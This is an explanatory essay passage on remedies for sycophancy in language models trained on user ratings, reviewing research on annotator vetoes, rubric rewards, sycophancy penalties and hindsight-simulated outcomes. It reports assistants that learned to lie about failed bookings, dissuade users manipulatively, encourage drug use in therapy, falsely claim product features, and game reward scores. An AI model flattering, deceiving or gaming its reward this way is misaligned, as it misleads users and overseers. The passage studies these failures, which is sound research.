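If users' ratings reward flattery, a developer could ask outsiders to check the ratings before training. An outsider should easily see that a therapy chatbot that encourages drug use doesn't deserve a thumbs-up. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, a workshop version of Williams and colleagues' paper, presents this check as a veto by outside annotators. In the experiments, however, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, stood in for the annotators.

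Williams and colleagues tried four kinds of veto. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful. In the second, it used a set of written principles to decide. The third removed conversations that scored above 2 on a five-point scale of harm. The fourth kept the vetoed conversations but trained the assistant to avoid such behaviour. All four often reduced harm, but none was clearly best.

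In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise such behaviour as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

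A reviewer of the short-story feedback could have the same trouble. If the reviewer rejects every answer that calls the beginner a rare new voice, training can still reward answers that say editors will notice the beginner's distinctive style, since each may look acceptable on its own.

Human reviewers might catch more than GPT-4o-mini did, but they would cost more and might wrongly reject fair encouragement. Adding ordinary annotators' data isn't a reliable substitute for checking. Williams and colleagues mixed two existing preference data sets, including Anthropic's, into the training, but harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these sets made up 75% of the data. The additions improved scores on safety benchmarks, so they could make a harmful assistant look safer.

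Han and colleagues at Meta had a related problem with real ratings, because users rarely gave hearts to refusals. They used a safety classifier to filter the data for their reward model, but this only slightly reduced the model's bias against justified refusals. They eventually kept the data and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

### Writing the standard down

Developers can also use a rubric, a list of separate qualities that each answer can have. They can then see and adjust how much each quality contributes to the reward. An ordinary reward model gives a single score, which may hide a preference for flattery.

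*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested such a reward with preferences from Gemma, an AI model that had been given Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but when the researchers calculated how much each rubric item contributed to Gemma's preferences, sycophancy had a positive weight.

Gemma had no story of its own, so this is further evidence that raters can reward flattery without a personal stake. It also shows that raters, whether people or models, may still reward flattery when their guidelines discourage it. The rubric helped by letting the researchers see the problem.

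They then required good qualities to have weights of zero or more and bad qualities to have weights of zero or less. If the preferences still favour sycophancy, this constraint will probably set its weight to zero, so flattery no longer raises the reward, but discouraging it would take a negative weight. *From Constitutions to Control* reports that penalising sycophancy made an assistant's ratings of identical content depend less on whether the user had expressed approval or disapproval.

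A rubric makes the criteria for rating clearer but can leave out qualities that matter. A reward model limited to the listed qualities has less opportunity to learn unlisted biases, but also less opportunity to learn something valuable that nobody thought to list. For example, a rubric for feedback on stories might reward honesty, specific advice and kindness but omit respect for what the writer was trying to do. If an assistant rewrote a beginner's quiet ghost story as a thriller, the beginner would notice the change, but the rubric score might not reflect it.

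### Penalising sycophancy directly

A developer can also measure sycophancy and subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. If m₁ is the average of e^(r/τ) among endorsing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones, the penalty on an endorsing answer is

λ = max(0, τ × log(m₁/m₀))

In the short-story example, the formula gives a flattery penalty of 0.4 for the users' ratings. This cancels the flattering answer's lead and lowers its chance from 98% back to the original 50%. For the annotators' ratings, the penalty is zero because training already reduces flattery. Shapira and colleagues proved that, of all solutions that prevent an increase in flattery, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least.

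The formula only stops training from increasing sycophancy. An assistant that flattered half of all beginners before training would still flatter half of them afterwards. The developer also has to detect which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit a detector's mistakes. They have not tested the correction in training, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose among several answers.

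OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training a released product with a sycophancy score as a reward signal. The company scored responses to conversations representative of real use. The table shows the results on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5's fast model | 0.052 |
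| GPT-5's reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. These live results make it less likely that the model had only learned to do well on a fixed set of messages.

However, OpenAI published only how much sycophancy fell in those tests, not its rate, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. Using the same score in training and testing can also leave problems undetected. If the score measures gushing praise but not a calm overestimate of a story's quality, training can replace one with the other and the score will improve. GPT-5.4, a later model, still overpraised some users in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, though their measure isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

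A penalty can also remove deserved praise. If the beginner's story is excellent, the correct answer may look much like the flattering one, and a scorer that reacts to enthusiasm will penalise it. A good scorer has to judge the story as well as the answer's tone, and it also has to penalise undeserved criticism, which can please a beginner with a low opinion of their own writing.

### Rating an answer after seeing what happens

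Users often rate an answer before they know whether it helped. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that training preference models on users' approval of potentially harmful conversations could create bad incentives. Collecting ratings later could reduce the problem, but some outcomes, such as a magazine's decision on a submission, might take months, and the developer might never learn of them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), simulated the outcomes of advice instead of waiting for them. After a user receives advice and makes a decision, a language model predicts the outcome, and the rater sees this prediction before rating the advice.

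An assistant can improve an immediate rating by making the user too optimistic. Basing the rating on a simulated outcome removes this incentive, even if the prediction is wrong, as long as the assistant's answer can't influence the simulation.

Liang and colleagues trained assistants to advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. Only the assistant could see the facts about each option. In training, a language model played the user and gave the ratings. As training on immediate ratings continued, users' satisfaction rose while the actual value of their decisions fell. For example, one assistant claimed that televisions without 8K resolution had it.

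The researchers then tested two trained assistants with 200 people who had to choose a product that met certain requirements. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
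| Average rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, and the difference became obvious only after they saw the outcome. Their immediate ratings would therefore not have helped a developer choose the better assistant.

The study found only weak evidence that this training also reduces sycophancy. On a separate benchmark, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the model trained with simulated outcomes 0.667. The participants also had no personal stake in the imaginary television's resolution, so the study doesn't show how hindsight affects people's enjoyment of praise.

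In the invented short-story example, hindsight would only have to reduce the value users place on flattery from 1.2 to below 0.8 for the candid answer to have the higher reward. A simulated rejection letter might do this if the simulation judged stories well. If the model playing the editor accepted every weak story, the flattering answer would keep its advantage even though the assistant hadn't influenced the editor.

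Endorsement is harder to test this way. A model can try to predict what would happen if someone quit their job to write full time, but simulating an apology after a quarrel would not show who was right.

### What outsiders would get wrong

Most of these remedies move authority from users to outsiders, who have to guess what the users were trying to do. Han and colleagues make this their main argument for training on user feedback. They write that annotators follow guidelines set by researchers, which may not match the varied goals of the people who use an assistant.

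Training can amplify outsiders' mistakes as much as users' vanity. Suppose the beginner gets two answers, neither of them flattering. The first recommends cutting the slow opening, and the second keeps it and suggests a stronger last line. The beginner made the opening slow on purpose and prefers the second answer, but annotators who don't know this rate the first 0.3 higher. With equal starting odds and a penalty of 0.1, an assistant trained on the annotators' ratings would recommend the cut about 95% of the time. Many beginners would get unsuitable advice, and a sycophancy test would not detect the problem.

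Developers can also learn from user ratings about failures that reviewers may never encounter. OpenAI kept using these ratings in GPT-5, whose system for choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model is trained partly on users' preferences and on when they switch models themselves. The ratings therefore influence which model answers, though a user could still prefer one model because it is more flattering.

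A developer could keep what users know by recording whether each answer concerns the rater and correcting for the extra value that people place on flattery of themselves. In the invented example, flattery is worth 1.0 more to users than to annotators, so the developer would subtract 1.0 from the reward that users' ratings give to flattering answers. But the developer would see only that users liked those answers more, not why. If 0.4 of the difference came from users knowing that the encouragement was deserved, subtracting all of it would penalise encouragement that the annotators had underrated. To choose the right correction, the developer would need to estimate how much of the difference comes from people valuing flattery of themselves, which the story swap would measure.
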